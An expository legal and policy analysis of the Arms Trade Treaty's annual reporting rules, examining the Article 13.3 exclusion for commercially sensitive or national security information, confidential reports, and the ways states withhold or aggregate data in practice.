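# National security exclusions and confidential filing in Arms Trade Treaty annual reports

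## The Arms Trade Treaty and its annual reports

The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) is an agreement among 118 states that sets common rules for the international trade in conventional arms, meaning weapons other than nuclear, chemical and biological ones. Each member must run a national export control system, refuse certain exports, and report its arms exports and imports every year. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on 2 April 2013, and it entered into force on 24 December 2014, ninety days after the fiftieth state ratified it. A later General Assembly resolution, *The Arms Trade Treaty*, includes both dates.

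The Arms Trade Treaty lets governments leave commercially sensitive or national security information out of their annual reports. Reporting practice also lets them file a whole report that the public never sees. The two are easy to confuse because sources describe both as secrecy, but omitted information is withheld from everyone who reads the report, while a confidential report is withheld only from the public.

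### What the treaty covers and whom it binds

Article 2(1) of the treaty (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Arms Trade Treaty*, 2015) lists eight categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery systems, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and missile launchers, and small arms and light weapons. Each state sets its own definitions, but for the first seven categories these may not cover less than the descriptions in the UN Register of Conventional Arms, an older reporting system, as they stood when the treaty entered into force. In the Register, for instance, a battle tank is an armoured fighting vehicle of at least 16.5 metric tons with a main gun of at least 75 millimetres.

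Articles 3 and 4 apply the same prohibitions and risk assessment to exports of ammunition and parts as to exports of the weapons themselves, but the annual report covers only the eight categories of weapons. A government that exports artillery shells must therefore assess the risks, but need not include the shells in its report. The treaty does not cover weapons that a state moves abroad for its own use and continues to own.

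The treaty had 118 States Parties, or states legally bound by it, on 26 August 2026, according to *Status of Participation* by the head of its Secretariat (Solmirano, 2026). Another 25 states had signed without ratifying, and 52 had done neither. China, France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom are States Parties. The United States, the world's largest arms exporter, signed in 2013 but told the UN in 2019 that it did not intend to become a party. Russia has never signed. By Solmirano's count, 33 of the 50 largest exporters in 2021–2025 are States Parties. In Europe, 93% of states are parties, compared with 23% in Asia.

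These absences limit what the reports cover even when no government withholds anything. States outside the treaty do not file reports, so an American sale to Poland can appear only in Poland's report on its imports, and an American sale to India cannot appear at all.

### What an exporter has to decide

Article 6 prohibits outright a State Party from authorising a transfer that would breach a UN Security Council arms embargo or the state's other international obligations. The state also may not authorise a transfer if it knows at the time that the weapons would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or certain other war crimes.

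Most exports raise no such certainty, and Article 7 requires a risk assessment for them. Before granting a licence, the exporting government must assess whether the arms would contribute to peace and security or undermine them, and whether they could be used to commit or facilitate serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism offences or organised crime. It must also take into account the risk of serious gender-based violence. It then considers measures that could reduce the danger, such as a programme agreed with the buyer. If an "overriding risk" remains, it must refuse the licence.

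The treaty does not define "overriding", and the exporting government makes the judgement itself. Article 7 does not require it to publish its reasoning. The annual report need not include the reasoning either, and has no column for refused licences. Readers see only the approved transfers. They can ask why a government considered a particular buyer acceptable, but they have fairly little evidence for judging compliance, and even less when the buyer's name or the quantity is missing.

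### Two kinds of report and no inspector

Article 13 requires an initial report and annual reports. The initial report is due within a year of the treaty's entry into force for the state concerned, and describes the laws, control lists, regulations and administrative measures the state uses to implement the treaty. A state files it once and then reports new measures "when appropriate". *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), a presentation by a Secretariat policy officer, reports that by late August 2026, 94 of the 116 states then due to file an initial report had done so, and the Secretariat had received only eight updates.

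Article 13.3 requires each State Party to report by 31 May each year on the previous calendar year's "authorized or actual exports and imports" in the eight categories. A new member's first report covers its first full calendar year in the treaty, so Colombia, a State Party since January 2025, first reports in 2027, on its 2026 transfers. Under this rule, 115 reports were due for 2025. Nijs counted 70 received, about three in ten of which were closed to the public.

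A state that traded nothing still has to report. It files a "nil" report for exports, imports or both. Madagascar, Monaco, Palau and Sierra Leone did so for both in 2024, according to *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025), a review from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. Without nil reports, readers could not tell a country with no arms trade from one that did not report.

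Article 12 supplies part of the raw material. Each State Party must keep records of its export authorisations or actual exports for at least ten years. For imports the treaty only encourages record-keeping, so a gap in an import report may reflect a ministry that never collected the figures. Paraguay described a related difficulty to other members in 2026: it struggles to reconcile administrative records with customs data, as the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) recounts. (CSP12 was the twelfth Conference of States Parties, the members' regular meeting.)

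The reports go to a small Secretariat. Its duties under Article 18 are to "receive, make available and distribute" them, maintain a list of national contacts, match requests for assistance with offers, and support the Conference. It also runs training and maintains the reporting forms. It has no inspectors and no mandate to demand the documents behind an entry or to rule that a report is false. The Conference can give it further duties and can review how the treaty is working, but the treaty creates no international body with the right to verify what states declare. A government that doubts another's report can raise the matter with that government. Under Article 19, anything beyond consultation, including arbitration, needs the consent of both sides.

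The Working Group on Transparency and Reporting, which the third Conference set up, handles detailed questions about reporting. It drafts templates and guidance, which remain non-binding after the Conference endorses them.

### The UN Register

The UN Register of Conventional Arms (UNROCA) collects much the same information, but reporting to it is voluntary. Every UN member may report, including the United States and Russia, and the UN publishes what it receives. The Register's seven main categories are the same as the treaty's first seven. The UN also invites states to report their trade in small arms and light weapons to the Register, while the treaty requires its parties to report this trade.

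Because the Register is voluntary, its rules can also be relaxed to keep states reporting. An expert group reviewing it for the United Nations in 2016 noted a decline in participation and proposed a "rolling" nil return, which would let a country with no plans to buy major weapons file once for up to three years. The treaty has no such option, so states parties must report every May.

Article 13.3 allows a state to send the Secretariat the same information it gave the Register. Under the Working Group's guidance, that information must include small arms. A state can also let the Secretariat forward its treaty report to the UN's disarmament office for use in the Register. The Secretariat forwarded 41 of the 70 reports for 2025, by Nijs's count.

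### One row of the reporting template

The treaty prescribes no format, but most states use a template that the Working Group revised in 2021; Nijs counted 55 such reports among the 70 for 2025. The version in the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Co-Chairs' Draft Report to CSP7* (2021) has one table for exports and another, almost identical, for imports. Each has nine columns. Suppose that a government delivers twelve second-hand tanks, built in a third country, to a neighbour. Its export row might look like this:

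| Column | Invented entry | Part of the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Category of arms | I. Battle tanks | Yes |
| 2–3. Authorised or actual export | Actual | Yes |
| 4–5. Number of items, value, or both | 12 items | Yes, one of the two |
| 6. Final importing state | The neighbour | Yes |
| 7. State of origin, if not the exporter | The country that built the tanks | No |
| 8. Description of the item | Model and variant | No |
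| 9. Comments on the transfer | Second-hand, for training | No |

The minimum in the right-hand column comes from the Working Group's guidance, and the template uses shading to mark anything beyond it. A state that omits the tank's model therefore still meets the guidance and does not need to cite national security. A government may also report the value of a shipment without the number of items, in which case readers cannot tell whether the money bought four modern tanks or forty old ones. For small arms, it may give one total for everything from pistols to light machine guns, since the breakdown by type is optional.

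A report can list several importing states under one category of arms. For example, the battle-tank row on one completed copy of the ATT Secretariat's *Annual Reporting Template* includes Czechia, Hungary and Poland. Such a row is informative only if the reader can tell what quantity went to each country.

Columns 2 and 3 need care because an authorisation is permission to export, while an actual export is a delivery. A licence granted in one year may lead to deliveries over the next five, or to none. Italy, for example, described the exports in its report for 2023 as "Licenses authorized in 2023". If the exporting state counts licences and the buyer counts tanks as they arrive, their figures can differ even when both are accurate. Figures can also differ because the template lets each state say whether it counts an export when the goods cross the border, when ownership passes or when control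 passes, and asks for a cut-off date.

### Three readers

A report goes to the Secretariat and can also reach the governments of other States Parties and the public, which includes journalists, researchers, members of parliament and states outside the treaty. The template has a separate box for each way of withholding information from these readers.

A government can tick a box on the title page to state that it has withheld some commercially sensitive or national security-related data. It removes the data before submitting the report. If the government in the example withholds the figure 12, the Secretariat, other governments and everyone else get a row without a number. The neighbour still knows from its own records how many tanks it received.

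A second box, on the first page of both the export and import forms, lets a government indicate whether that form "may be made publicly available". The Secretariat uses the answer to decide where on its website to put the form. Ticking "no" doesn't remove any data from the form, and other States Parties can still read it, but the public cannot. Sources call the result a private, confidential or restricted report. Because each form has its own box, a state can publish its export report and keep its import report private, or vice versa.

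Other States Parties may learn more from a private report than from a public one, because it can contain figures that a cautious ministry would have cut from a public report. Researchers learn less from a private report than from a public one that withholds some data, since the public report can still show them that tanks went to a neighbouring country and that the number is missing. A government can also make its report private and withhold data from it. Other States Parties can then see the gaps and any ticked box acknowledging them, but the public can see neither.

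## What Article 13.3 allows a state to leave out

Article 13.3 of the treaty requires states to report and also lets them leave some information out. Its last sentence reads: "Reports may exclude commercially sensitive or national security information." A government can rely on this sentence to withhold, for example, the number of tanks it sold. A government that wants to keep its whole report from the public relies instead on an earlier sentence about what the Secretariat does with reports. The negotiators never settled what that earlier sentence means.

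### The four sentences

The opening sentence of Article 13.3 creates the duty to report but does not list the facts a report must contain. *Reporting Authorized or Actual Exports and Imports of Conventional Arms* (ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting, 2017), a draft question-and-answer guide that Belgium first wrote, describes the template's minimum as a common understanding and "not a Treaty obligation". The Working Group (2022) later proposed updating the guide to match a revised template.

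A government needs permission to omit a fact only if the treaty would otherwise require it. Suppose it reports exporting forty tanks to four named countries but does not say how many went to each. The guide strongly encourages a breakdown by country, but the treaty does not require one, so the government can argue that it did not need to invoke national security.

The next sentence covers circulation: "Reports shall be made available, and distributed to States Parties by the Secretariat." Whether this requires public access is a separate dispute, discussed below.

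Article 13.3 also lets a state reuse information it gave the UN Register. Small Arms Survey's *Breaking New Ground?* (2014), a chapter by an observer of the negotiations, explains this partly as a response to states that feared too heavy a reporting burden. Some governments later claimed that the voluntary Register was the basis for treaty reporting, according to *Here's the thing about transparency* (Acheson, 2015), a commentary from the first Conference of States Parties. The wording hardly supports that claim. A report "may" contain the same information, which gives states a convenient source of data but does not make their duty to report voluntary.

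The exclusion, in the last sentence of Article 13.3, applies only to annual reports. Article 13.1, which covers initial reports, has no equivalent, so the treaty does not expressly permit a state to leave security information out of the description of its export laws and control lists. Much of that material is public anyway, because it is law.

### Who decides what is sensitive

The treaty defines neither "commercially sensitive" nor "national security" information. "Commercially sensitive" could cover a price, a contract term or the identity of a company's customer. For example, if a report shows twelve tanks and a total price of 60 million euros, a rival manufacturer can work out that the buyer paid 5 million for each.

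"National security information" is vaguer, partly because the text does not specify whose security counts. An exporter may have no concerns about disclosing a sale of air defence missiles, while the buyer wants to hide how many it has. Under the guide, the exporter's duty to report does not depend on the buyer's consent. But an exporter that wants to keep a good customer could treat the buyer's request as affecting its own security, and nothing in the text clearly rules this out.

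The guide acknowledges that the treaty sets no criteria for omissions and that states have discretion. It says they should keep the treaty's transparency purpose in mind and assess case by case whether an omission is in the public interest. But each government makes that assessment itself, and the treaty does not require it to record the result.

The treaty also doesn't require a state to disclose that it has left something out. The template includes a question about this, but the guide describes the answer as voluntary, while noting that disclosure avoids needless questions when two countries' reports don't match. Without disclosure, readers won't notice that a whole row is missing, though they may notice an empty cell.

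Lawyers call an exception "self-judging" if the state that invokes it also decides, wholly or largely, whether it applies. Treaties often signal this with a phrase such as "which it considers necessary". Article 13.3 has no such phrase. Article 15, by comparison, asks States Parties to cooperate "consistent with their respective security interests", which ties the limit more closely to each government's own view. One can therefore argue that a government can be wrong about whether a figure is national security information under Article 13.3.

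No body is responsible for telling a state that it has left out more than Article 13.3 allows. Under Article 17, the Conference of States Parties can consider questions of interpretation and adopt recommendations, but the treaty gives it no procedure for ruling on one country's omission. According to the guide, the treaty also provides no specific sanctions for breaching the reporting duty, even when a state knowingly submits incorrect information. In practice, the exclusion therefore works as a self-judging clause, although it is not worded as one.

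### From one figure to a whole report

On a broad reading, "information" in Article 13.3 has no size limit, so a government could omit one number, the existence of a deal, or everything about the trade in a certain weapon. The preamble gives this reading some support, since it recognises states' legitimate "political, security, economic and commercial interests" in the arms trade.

On a narrow reading, the exception in Article 13.3 cannot be so broad that the duty to report disappears. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires states to perform their treaty obligations in good faith and to interpret a treaty's words in light of its object and purpose. One purpose of the Arms Trade Treaty, stated in Article 1, is to promote transparency. Similarly, Acheson recounts that Portugal described the treaty at the 2015 Conference as based on good faith, cooperation, transparency and accountability.

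The two readings barely differ on whether a state can withhold a single figure. Both would let an exporter leave out the number of missiles in a delivery if an enemy could use it to work out how long the buyer could keep fighting. The guide also points to a milder option, reporting a value instead of a number. The template includes this option so that states can protect sensitive information without simply withholding it.

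Whether a state may leave out an entire transfer is a harder question. Sometimes the existence of a deal is itself sensitive, and a row with only the quantity withheld would reveal it. Article 13.3 does not limit exclusions to details within a row, so omitting the whole row seems permissible in such cases. But if the secret deal was the country's only export that year, a "nil" report would be false, and Article 13.3 does not permit false declarations. The government would have to file an incomplete report without claiming that it had nothing to report.

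The narrow reading starts to matter when a state leaves out a whole category of weapons. A ministry that decides never to report missiles has made a rule in advance without examining any particular piece of information. The guide states that "blanket omissions would not seem appropriate", and its case-by-case test supports the same conclusion. A defender of the broad reading could reply that every missile sale by a small country in a tense region is sensitive, so case-by-case review would also leave out all of them. That might be true for a few countries, but it is hard to believe for a large exporter with dozens of customers.

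The permission does not reasonably extend to a whole report. The last sentence of Article 13.3 concerns what "reports" may exclude, so a state must still submit a report. A state that sends nothing has failed to file, and one that sends a title page and an empty table has filed in form only. If the permission covered such a filing, the opening sentence would require almost nothing.

Control Arms' *CSP2018 WGTR Intervention* (2018), a statement by a campaign coalition to the Working Group, noted that some treaty reports covered less than the same country's report to the UN Register. This makes the broad reading harder to defend, even for small omissions, because it is difficult to see how a figure on a public UN website could still be national security information. The gaps may also come from careless form-filling or poor communication between ministries. States need not give reasons, so outsiders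 cannot tell which explanation applies.

### Records and answers on request

The exclusion does not affect the Article 12 requirement to keep records of exports or the Article 7.6 requirement that an exporting state answer certain questions about its authorisations.

| Provision | What the state must do | Who can see the information | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 12.1 and 12.4 | Keep records of export authorisations or actual exports for at least ten years | No outside reader has a right of access | "pursuant to its national laws and regulations" |
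| Article 7.6 | Make "appropriate information" about an export authorisation available on request | The importing State Party, and States Parties through which the arms pass | "subject to its national laws, practices or policies" |
| Article 13.3 | Report exports and imports every year | The Secretariat and all States Parties; public access is disputed | May exclude commercially sensitive or national security information |

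Article 12 has no security exclusion, so a government that leaves a missile sale out of its report must still keep a record of the authorisation or the delivery. Small Arms Survey suggests that the article may refer to national laws to respect rules on private or sensitive information, but this would affect how a ministry keeps its records more than whether it keeps them. The treaty gives other countries no right to see these records. A national auditor or a parliamentary committee might have that right under domestic law, so a transaction left out of the report could still be scrutinised.

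Article 7.6 covers information shared between governments, and only on request. The article's qualification is arguably looser than the one in Article 13.3, because an exporter can cite its "practices or policies" as well as its laws. The buyer usually knows the details already, so the provision matters more to a transit country, which may know little about a shipment passing through its port. A neighbour that fears the buyer's military build-up has no right to ask under Article 7.6 unless the arms cross its territory. The treaty's main source of information for that neighbour is the annual report, from which the exporter may have removed the relevant row.

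The contrast with Article 7.6 also gives the narrow reading some support. The drafters made the duty in Article 7.6 subject to national practices and policies but did not put those words in Article 13.3. An exclusion from the annual report should therefore depend on the nature of the information, and a ministry's usual practice of withholding it should not be enough alone.

### Whether reports must be public

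A private report does not depend on the exclusion, so the government need not claim that anything in it is sensitive. Whether the report can be kept private depends only on whether the requirement that reports "shall be made available, and distributed to States Parties" allows them to be withheld from everyone else.

Article 13.3 can reasonably be read as requiring reports to be public. Under it, reports must be "made available, and distributed to States Parties", and "made available" adds almost nothing if only States Parties receive them. Elsewhere the drafters named the recipients when they wanted to limit them. Under Article 5.4, the Secretariat makes national control lists "available to other States Parties", and under Article 18.3 it makes the list of contact points "available to States Parties". But Article 18.3 names no recipient for reports, which the Secretariat must "receive, make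 available and distribute". The preamble also recognises a role for civil society in supporting the treaty's implementation, which is difficult to do without information.

The case for the states-only reading also starts from Article 5.4, which encourages States Parties to make their control lists "publicly available". The drafters could have used "publicly" for reports too, but did not. Grammatically, "to States Parties" can go with both "made available" and "distributed". Article 1 also says that transparency should help in "building confidence among States Parties", and reports exchanged between governments could serve that aim. The argument from the comma in the English text is weak unless the other five equally authentic language versions support it.

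Most commentators have not claimed that the text requires publication. Small Arms Survey considers the phrase and the placement of the comma ambiguous and does not choose a reading. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that the treaty does not explicitly state that reports will be public. Acheson, who campaigns for open reports, concedes this but argues from the treaty's purposes that governments cannot be accountable for arms sales that the people affected cannot see.

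Governments also disagree about whether reports should be public. According to Acheson, "some states", which are not named, claimed in 2015 that they should not be. In more recent Working Group discussions, summarised in an ATT Secretariat document, some delegations called for better public availability. Asking for this improvement does not amount to accusing any state of a breach.

Practice supports the states-only reading. According to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting, each state must decide how widely to share its report, but giving other States Parties access is "a clear treaty obligation". The Secretariat publishes a report unless the government explicitly tells it not to. The second Conference endorsed a template with a tick-box for this choice. Under a later mandate, in an ATT Secretariat document, Working Group members are asked to exchange "practices, challenges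 and limitations" on public availability. States treat initial reports the same way. Article 13.1 uses the same words about availability, and Nijs found that 23 of 94 initial reports were not public in August 2026.

Under the Vienna Convention, later practice can count in interpreting a treaty if it shows that the parties agree on its meaning. Endorsing a voluntary form is not a formal legal interpretation, and governments that tolerate private reports may still think them wrong. But it would be odd for the members to recommend a form with a box for keeping a report private if they thought doing so broke the treaty. Neither reading is much stronger on the text alone, and after a decade of this practice I would not expect a court to find that a private report breaches Article 13.3.

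The guide asks governments to remember, before they make a report confidential, that they can already leave sensitive details out of it. Some may not realise this. *Transparency and reporting and use of information*, from the British policy forum Wilton Park, links worries about national security to a misunderstanding of what reporting involves in practice.

### How the wording came about

Governments prepared the treaty at four meetings between July 2010 and February 2012, then negotiated it at conferences in July 2012 and March 2013. Small Arms Survey reports that public access to reports was important to many states and remained contentious throughout. More generally, it notes that some exporting countries wanted the treaty to require no more than they already did.

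The president of the July 2012 conference, Roberto García Moritán of Argentina, released a first consolidated draft on 24 July. Acheson (2012) records in *Options versus obligations* that Liberia objected to the draft's frequent escape phrases, such as "to the extent possible". García Moritán circulated a revised text two days later. The Arms Control Association reported that the conference ended without agreement after the United States and several other countries asked for more time.

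*Finishing the job*, a critique by the development charity Oxfam, objected to the draft treaty's Article 10 on reporting, which already contained the exclusion. The article did not explicitly provide for public reports, and its exemptions for "national security" and "commercially sensitive" data meant states might withhold vital information even from the Secretariat. Oxfam also wanted reports to cover ammunition and parts.

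The General Assembly made the July draft the basis for the March 2013 conference. The final text moved reporting to Article 13 but kept the exclusion, still did not mention public reports, and still left ammunition and parts out of the reports. The negotiators did tighten other provisions. For example, they limited an early clause protecting obligations under other agreements to obligations consistent with the treaty. Iran, North Korea and Syria then blocked consensus, and the General Assembly adopted the text by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

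The argument resumed in 2015 over the reporting template. According to Acheson, the Swedish diplomat who led the drafting admitted that so much choice over what to report would cancel out the value of a standard form, because readers could not compare countries. He defended the choice as a way to let governments with security or commercial worries report comfortably. Acheson answered that the treaty's objective was not to make governments comfortable. Both had a point, but the diplomat had a practical concern that a strict form might produce fewer reports.

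States could still change the rule. The treaty has allowed amendments since December 2020, six years after it entered into force. If states cannot reach consensus on an amendment, a three-quarters majority of those voting can adopt it. The amendment would bind only the states that accept it, and only after a majority of all States Parties (60 of today's 118) have done so. Agreeing on a shared interpretation would be easier. Control Arms' *CSP12 Document Summaries* (2026) includes a suggestion that members identify provisions whose meaning needs clarification, though the suggestion does not single out Article 13.

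### What a tribunal would add

A dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO) shows how outside review of a security exception can work. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's main treaty on goods, lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations". That wording seems to leave more to a government's own judgment than anything in Article 13.3 does.

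In 2016 Russia restricted the transit of goods from Ukraine across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Ukraine challenged the restrictions at the WTO, and Russia replied that it alone could judge its security needs. The panel in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019) disagreed and decided for itself whether an emergency existed. It let Russia define its essential security interests but required good faith, and it checked that the restrictions were a plausible way to protect those interests. The panel found that Russia met these tests and ruled in its favour.

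The review was lenient, but a government still had to identify an interest and connect its conduct to that interest. An exporting state could easily do that if it were omitting last month's missile delivery to a country at war, but it would struggle to justify omitting a ten-year-old pistol sale that the buyer had already made public.

Another provision of the same trade agreement is closer to Article 13.3. It lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The panel did not decide the case under that provision, so its ruling is only an indirect guide to how a tribunal would treat withheld information.

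Ukraine could bring its WTO case against Russia without Russia's consent, but arbitration under the Arms Trade Treaty needs the consent of both sides. Ukraine also knew that Russia had stopped its goods, whereas a government reading another's annual report may not know that a sale is missing. Even a tribunal with full powers would therefore be of little use unless states also had to disclose their omissions.

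## How states withhold information inside a report

A government can withhold anything from a single price to an entire arms deal, and readers of its annual report may not notice. The mildest methods, such as reporting the number of items but not their value, do not depend on the exclusion in Article 13.3, because the Working Group's minimum calls for only one of the two.

### One export reported eight ways

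Suppose a government delivers 24 armoured combat vehicles in one year, 18 to Country A for €72 million and six to Country B for €24 million. The table runs from a complete entry for these deliveries to no entry.

| Technique | What the report shows | What a reader can still infer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing withheld | 18 to A for €72 million; 6 to B for €24 million | Each vehicle cost about €4 million |
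| Value instead of quantity | €72 million to A; €24 million to B | A spent three times as much as B. If such vehicles cost €3–6 million each, A received 12–24 and B received 4–8 |
| Quantity instead of value | 18 to A; 6 to B | The size of each delivery, but not the price |
| Recipients without a split | 24 to A and B for €96 million | The average price. Each buyer received between 1 and 23 |
| "Multiple states" | 24 to "multiple states" for €96 million | The average price, and that there were at least two buyers |
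| Weapon type only | Armoured combat vehicles; everything else "classified" | At least one vehicle went somewhere, and the government is deliberately hiding the rest |
| Blank cells | Armoured combat vehicles, marked as an actual export; other cells empty | At least one vehicle probably went somewhere. The blanks could mean secrecy, missing records or a mistake |
| Omitted transfer | Nothing | Nothing. The reader may conclude that there was no export |

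Listing the recipients without showing how many items each received does the most harm when one buyer is much riskier than the other. If Country B is fighting a civil war, it matters a great deal whether it received one vehicle or 23. An omitted transfer is hard to spot because the template has a preprinted row for every category of weapon, so the row for armoured combat vehicles is empty whether the government exported none or left out its only sale.

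### Numbers and values

The UN Register normally measures transfers by the number of items. The Arms Trade Treaty's template also lets states report value instead, an option that the Working Group's guide, in a passage Stohl and Bramlett quote, links to "the more binding nature" of treaty reporting. A government can keep a number out of the Register by not reporting, but the treaty requires States Parties to report.

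Few governments rely on the option to report values instead of numbers of items. Stohl and Bramlett examined the 50 public reports for 2024 that were available in early October 2025. Of the 35 that included exports, 27 gave numbers of items and eight gave a mix of numbers and values. No state reported only values for either exports or imports. Australia used the option much as the Working Group intended when it gave the value, but not the number, of the unmanned combat aircraft it sent to Ukraine.

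Reporting the value of weapons instead of their number may hide little when outsiders know roughly what a weapon costs, and it does not help when the price itself is sensitive. The draft template in the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Introductory Paper for Meeting of 28-29 April 2021* (2021) lets a state choose between number and value for each category of weapon, but advises it to keep to that choice over time. A ministry that normally reports the number of armoured vehicles but switches to values for one year makes its figures harder to compare and signals that it considers that year's sales sensitive.

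States so commonly report the number of weapons without their value that the omission usually needs no explanation. Sweden, however, gave the numbers for its 2024 exports of armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery and combat aircraft and marked the values "classified". Compared with an empty value column, the label adds only that the government has the figures and considers them secret.

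### Merged recipients

Aggregation means merging entries so that readers cannot see how many weapons went to, or came from, each country. Denmark, for example, named the countries for which it had authorised exports of armoured combat vehicles in 2024 but did not say how many each could receive. Ireland, Jamaica, Malta and Sweden did the same for some or all of their small arms exports. Norway disclosed less, giving the destination of several major weapons exports as "multiple states". Norway and Denmark used that phrase for many small arms exports, and Botswana described the source of every import as "various".

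Over ten years of reporting, roughly a third of the states that have published a report have aggregated their small arms data at some point. Costa and Holtom (2026), in *Arms Trade Treaty reporting on small arms transfers*, a brief from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, found that seven of these states have always aggregated their data on small arms exports, imports or both. Another 17 have switched from separate figures to aggregated ones at least once. Stohl and Bramlett counted 90 states that had filed at least one required report by October 2025, and Costa and Holtom found 16 that had never filed a public one, which leaves about 74 states with public reports.

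The 17 states that switched are harder to excuse than states that never collected figures by country, because they evidently had the data once. Some may have lost staff or changed their record systems, but others probably decided to disclose less. Sweden explained in its 2024 report that it listed the recipients of its small arms together because the number and value of those exports were "classified".

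The Working Group has discussed aggregation without trying to forbid it. Its 2021 paper invited states to share their practices and difficulties, but ruled out a debate on whether the treaty requires separate figures. The paper does mention that aggregation would limit the searchable database of annual reports that states were considering. The Secretariat suggested that users might want to find out how many warships one country had exported to another in 2017, but an entry with three buyers and a single total would not show this.

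### Missing details and missing transfers

For its imports of major weapons in 2024, Sweden disclosed only the general category of weapon. It marked everything else "classified", including the supplying country. The category alone can reveal very little because the treaty's categories are broad. "Armoured combat vehicles" covers both a vehicle built to carry four infantrymen and one armed with a missile launcher. In 2025, a UN expert group recommended that states give the model or type of weapon in their Register reports, since weapons in the same category can differ greatly in capability. Costa and Holtom count 49 Arms Trade Treaty members that have already given such details for small arms.

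A blank cell is harder to interpret than one marked "classified". Iceland's annual reports, for instance, have all given only the number of items, without naming any buyer or supplier. Iceland may consider the names sensitive, or it may not sort its records by country. Its report for 2024 did not indicate that it had withheld anything.

Poland stated in a note to its 2024 report that it had excluded imports of "certain categories" of major weapons, in accordance with Article 13.3. But the report listed no imports of major weapons at all, only small arms and light weapons. The United States is not a party to the treaty, so any tanks it delivered to Poland in 2024 would not appear in any country's annual report.

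A state may omit transfers for reasons other than secrecy. The Czech Republic left out its imports from other European Union (EU) countries, explaining that those countries' export reports already included them. This saves work, but readers can find the transfers only if the exporting countries publish their reports. By October 2025, four EU members, including France, had not filed a report for 2024, and another five had withheld theirs from the public. Readers therefore had no 2024 report in which to look up those nine countries' sales to the Czech Republic.

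### Exports to Ukraine

At least five states indicated that they had withheld information about arms they sent to Ukraine in 2024, according to Stohl and Bramlett. They did so in noticeably different ways:

| Exporter | What it disclosed | What it withheld | How readers could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | AIM-9M Sidewinder missiles went to Ukraine | The number of missiles | A comment citing "security reasons" |
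| Netherlands | F-16 combat aircraft, an air defence missile system and heavy machine guns went to Ukraine | The numbers | A comment citing Dutch security regulations |
| Australia | The type or value of weapons sent to Ukraine | Some numbers, and in some cases the value too | Blank cells, and a ticked box on the title page |
| Denmark | The type or value of weapons sent to Ukraine | The number in at least one case | Blank cells, and a ticked box on the title page |
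| Poland | That it had made donations to Ukraine | Every donation | A general note in the report |

Belgium and the Netherlands disclosed their decisions to transfer arms but withheld the military details. Readers can ask whether Belgium should be sending Sidewinder missiles to Ukraine, a country at war, and whether it assessed the risks properly, without the report revealing to Russia how many missiles Ukraine received.

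Australia and Denmark both ticked the box stating that they had withheld something, and both left numbers blank next to Ukraine's name. The two are fairly clearly connected, but neither government confirmed this in a comment. A blank cell doesn't always mean secrecy, even in an entry about Ukraine. Portugal left the importing state column empty for its major weapons exports but wrote in the comments that each was a donation to Ukraine, and it did not indicate that it had withheld anything.

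Poland's approach is the hardest for outsiders to assess because its note does not show whether the donations were tanks or rifles. Readers therefore cannot compare them with the risks the treaty requires an exporter to consider. Poland could argue that disclosing even the type of weapon would let Russia prepare for it. That seems a good reason to hide a new weapon until Ukraine first uses it, but it is a much weaker reason to leave out a whole year's donations, some of which Russian forces had presumably already faced in battle.

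### The withholding box

The withholding box on the template's title page takes a yes or no answer. A government that ticks "yes" then sees the request "please consider providing more information on a voluntary basis". In its more specific 2021 draft, the Working Group suggested that the government explain why it had withheld information and what kind of information it was.

The invitation matters because the box alone gives readers little information. One answer covers both exports and imports, and both commercial and security reasons. A government ticks the same "yes" whether it has removed one price or fifty deals. If it adds nothing else, readers know that the report is incomplete but not where the gaps are. Sweden's "classified" labels solve this by marking the gaps. Poland's notes solve it partly, since they identify the kinds of transfer it left out but not how many.

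Stohl and Bramlett found that 15 of the 50 states with public reports for 2024, or 30%, indicated that they had withheld information. Fourteen did so by ticking "yes": Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Montenegro, Norway, Panama, Poland, Romania, South Korea and Sweden. The Netherlands used the UN Register's format, which has no box for this, and disclosed the omissions in its comments.

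More states probably withheld information than Stohl and Bramlett counted, because they could count only what governments disclosed. Canada, Greece and the United Kingdom used the format of the UN Register of Conventional Arms, which had no box for declaring that data had been withheld. A state that used the treaty's template could omit data and still tick "no" or leave the box empty, and the Secretariat could not check the answer.

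The count also excludes the 22 states that filed private reports for 2024. Adding them to the 15 that disclosed omissions gives 37 of the 72 states that had filed by October 2025, so just over half had either withheld their whole report from the public or acknowledged that the public version was incomplete.

Some of the gaps outside the 15 may have nothing to do with sensitive information. Costa Rica, Guyana and Mexico, for example, did not name the supplier of any of their imports and did not indicate that they had withheld anything. Their import records may not show the supplier. A government might also tick "yes" by accident, which would inflate the count, though this is probably a smaller problem than undeclared omissions. The ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting found that some states had misunderstood a different tick-box, on public access, and had made their reports private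 by mistake.

### Sweden's missing missile numbers

At the treaty's third conference, in September 2017, Sweden defended withholding some data for "military secrecy" by saying that most of its report was public. Pytlak (2017) rejected this defence in *Out of the shadows and into reality*, a commentary written during the conference, arguing that public reporting "cannot be a half measure".

Pytlak was right that the defence did not justify any particular omission, because publishing most of a report does not make the missing figures sensitive. But Sweden's approach compares well with keeping the whole report confidential, which several other states had started to do by then.

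Costa and Holtom write that Sweden later used the Working Group to explain why it does not report the number of missiles it exports. Sweden had left these numbers out of its UN Register reports for decades. Costa and Holtom do not give Sweden's reasons, but they write that it had never publicly explained the practice before. That seems to conflict with Pytlak's account, but both can be correct if Sweden defended military secrecy in general in 2017 and explained the missile numbers only later.

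A decades-old practice of withholding missile numbers looks like the "blanket omissions" that the Working Group's guide discourages. Stohl and Bramlett likewise recommend that governments review each case and withhold only the sensitive details. They suggest that a government consider publishing a value, or just the general type of weapon, before omitting a transfer entirely.

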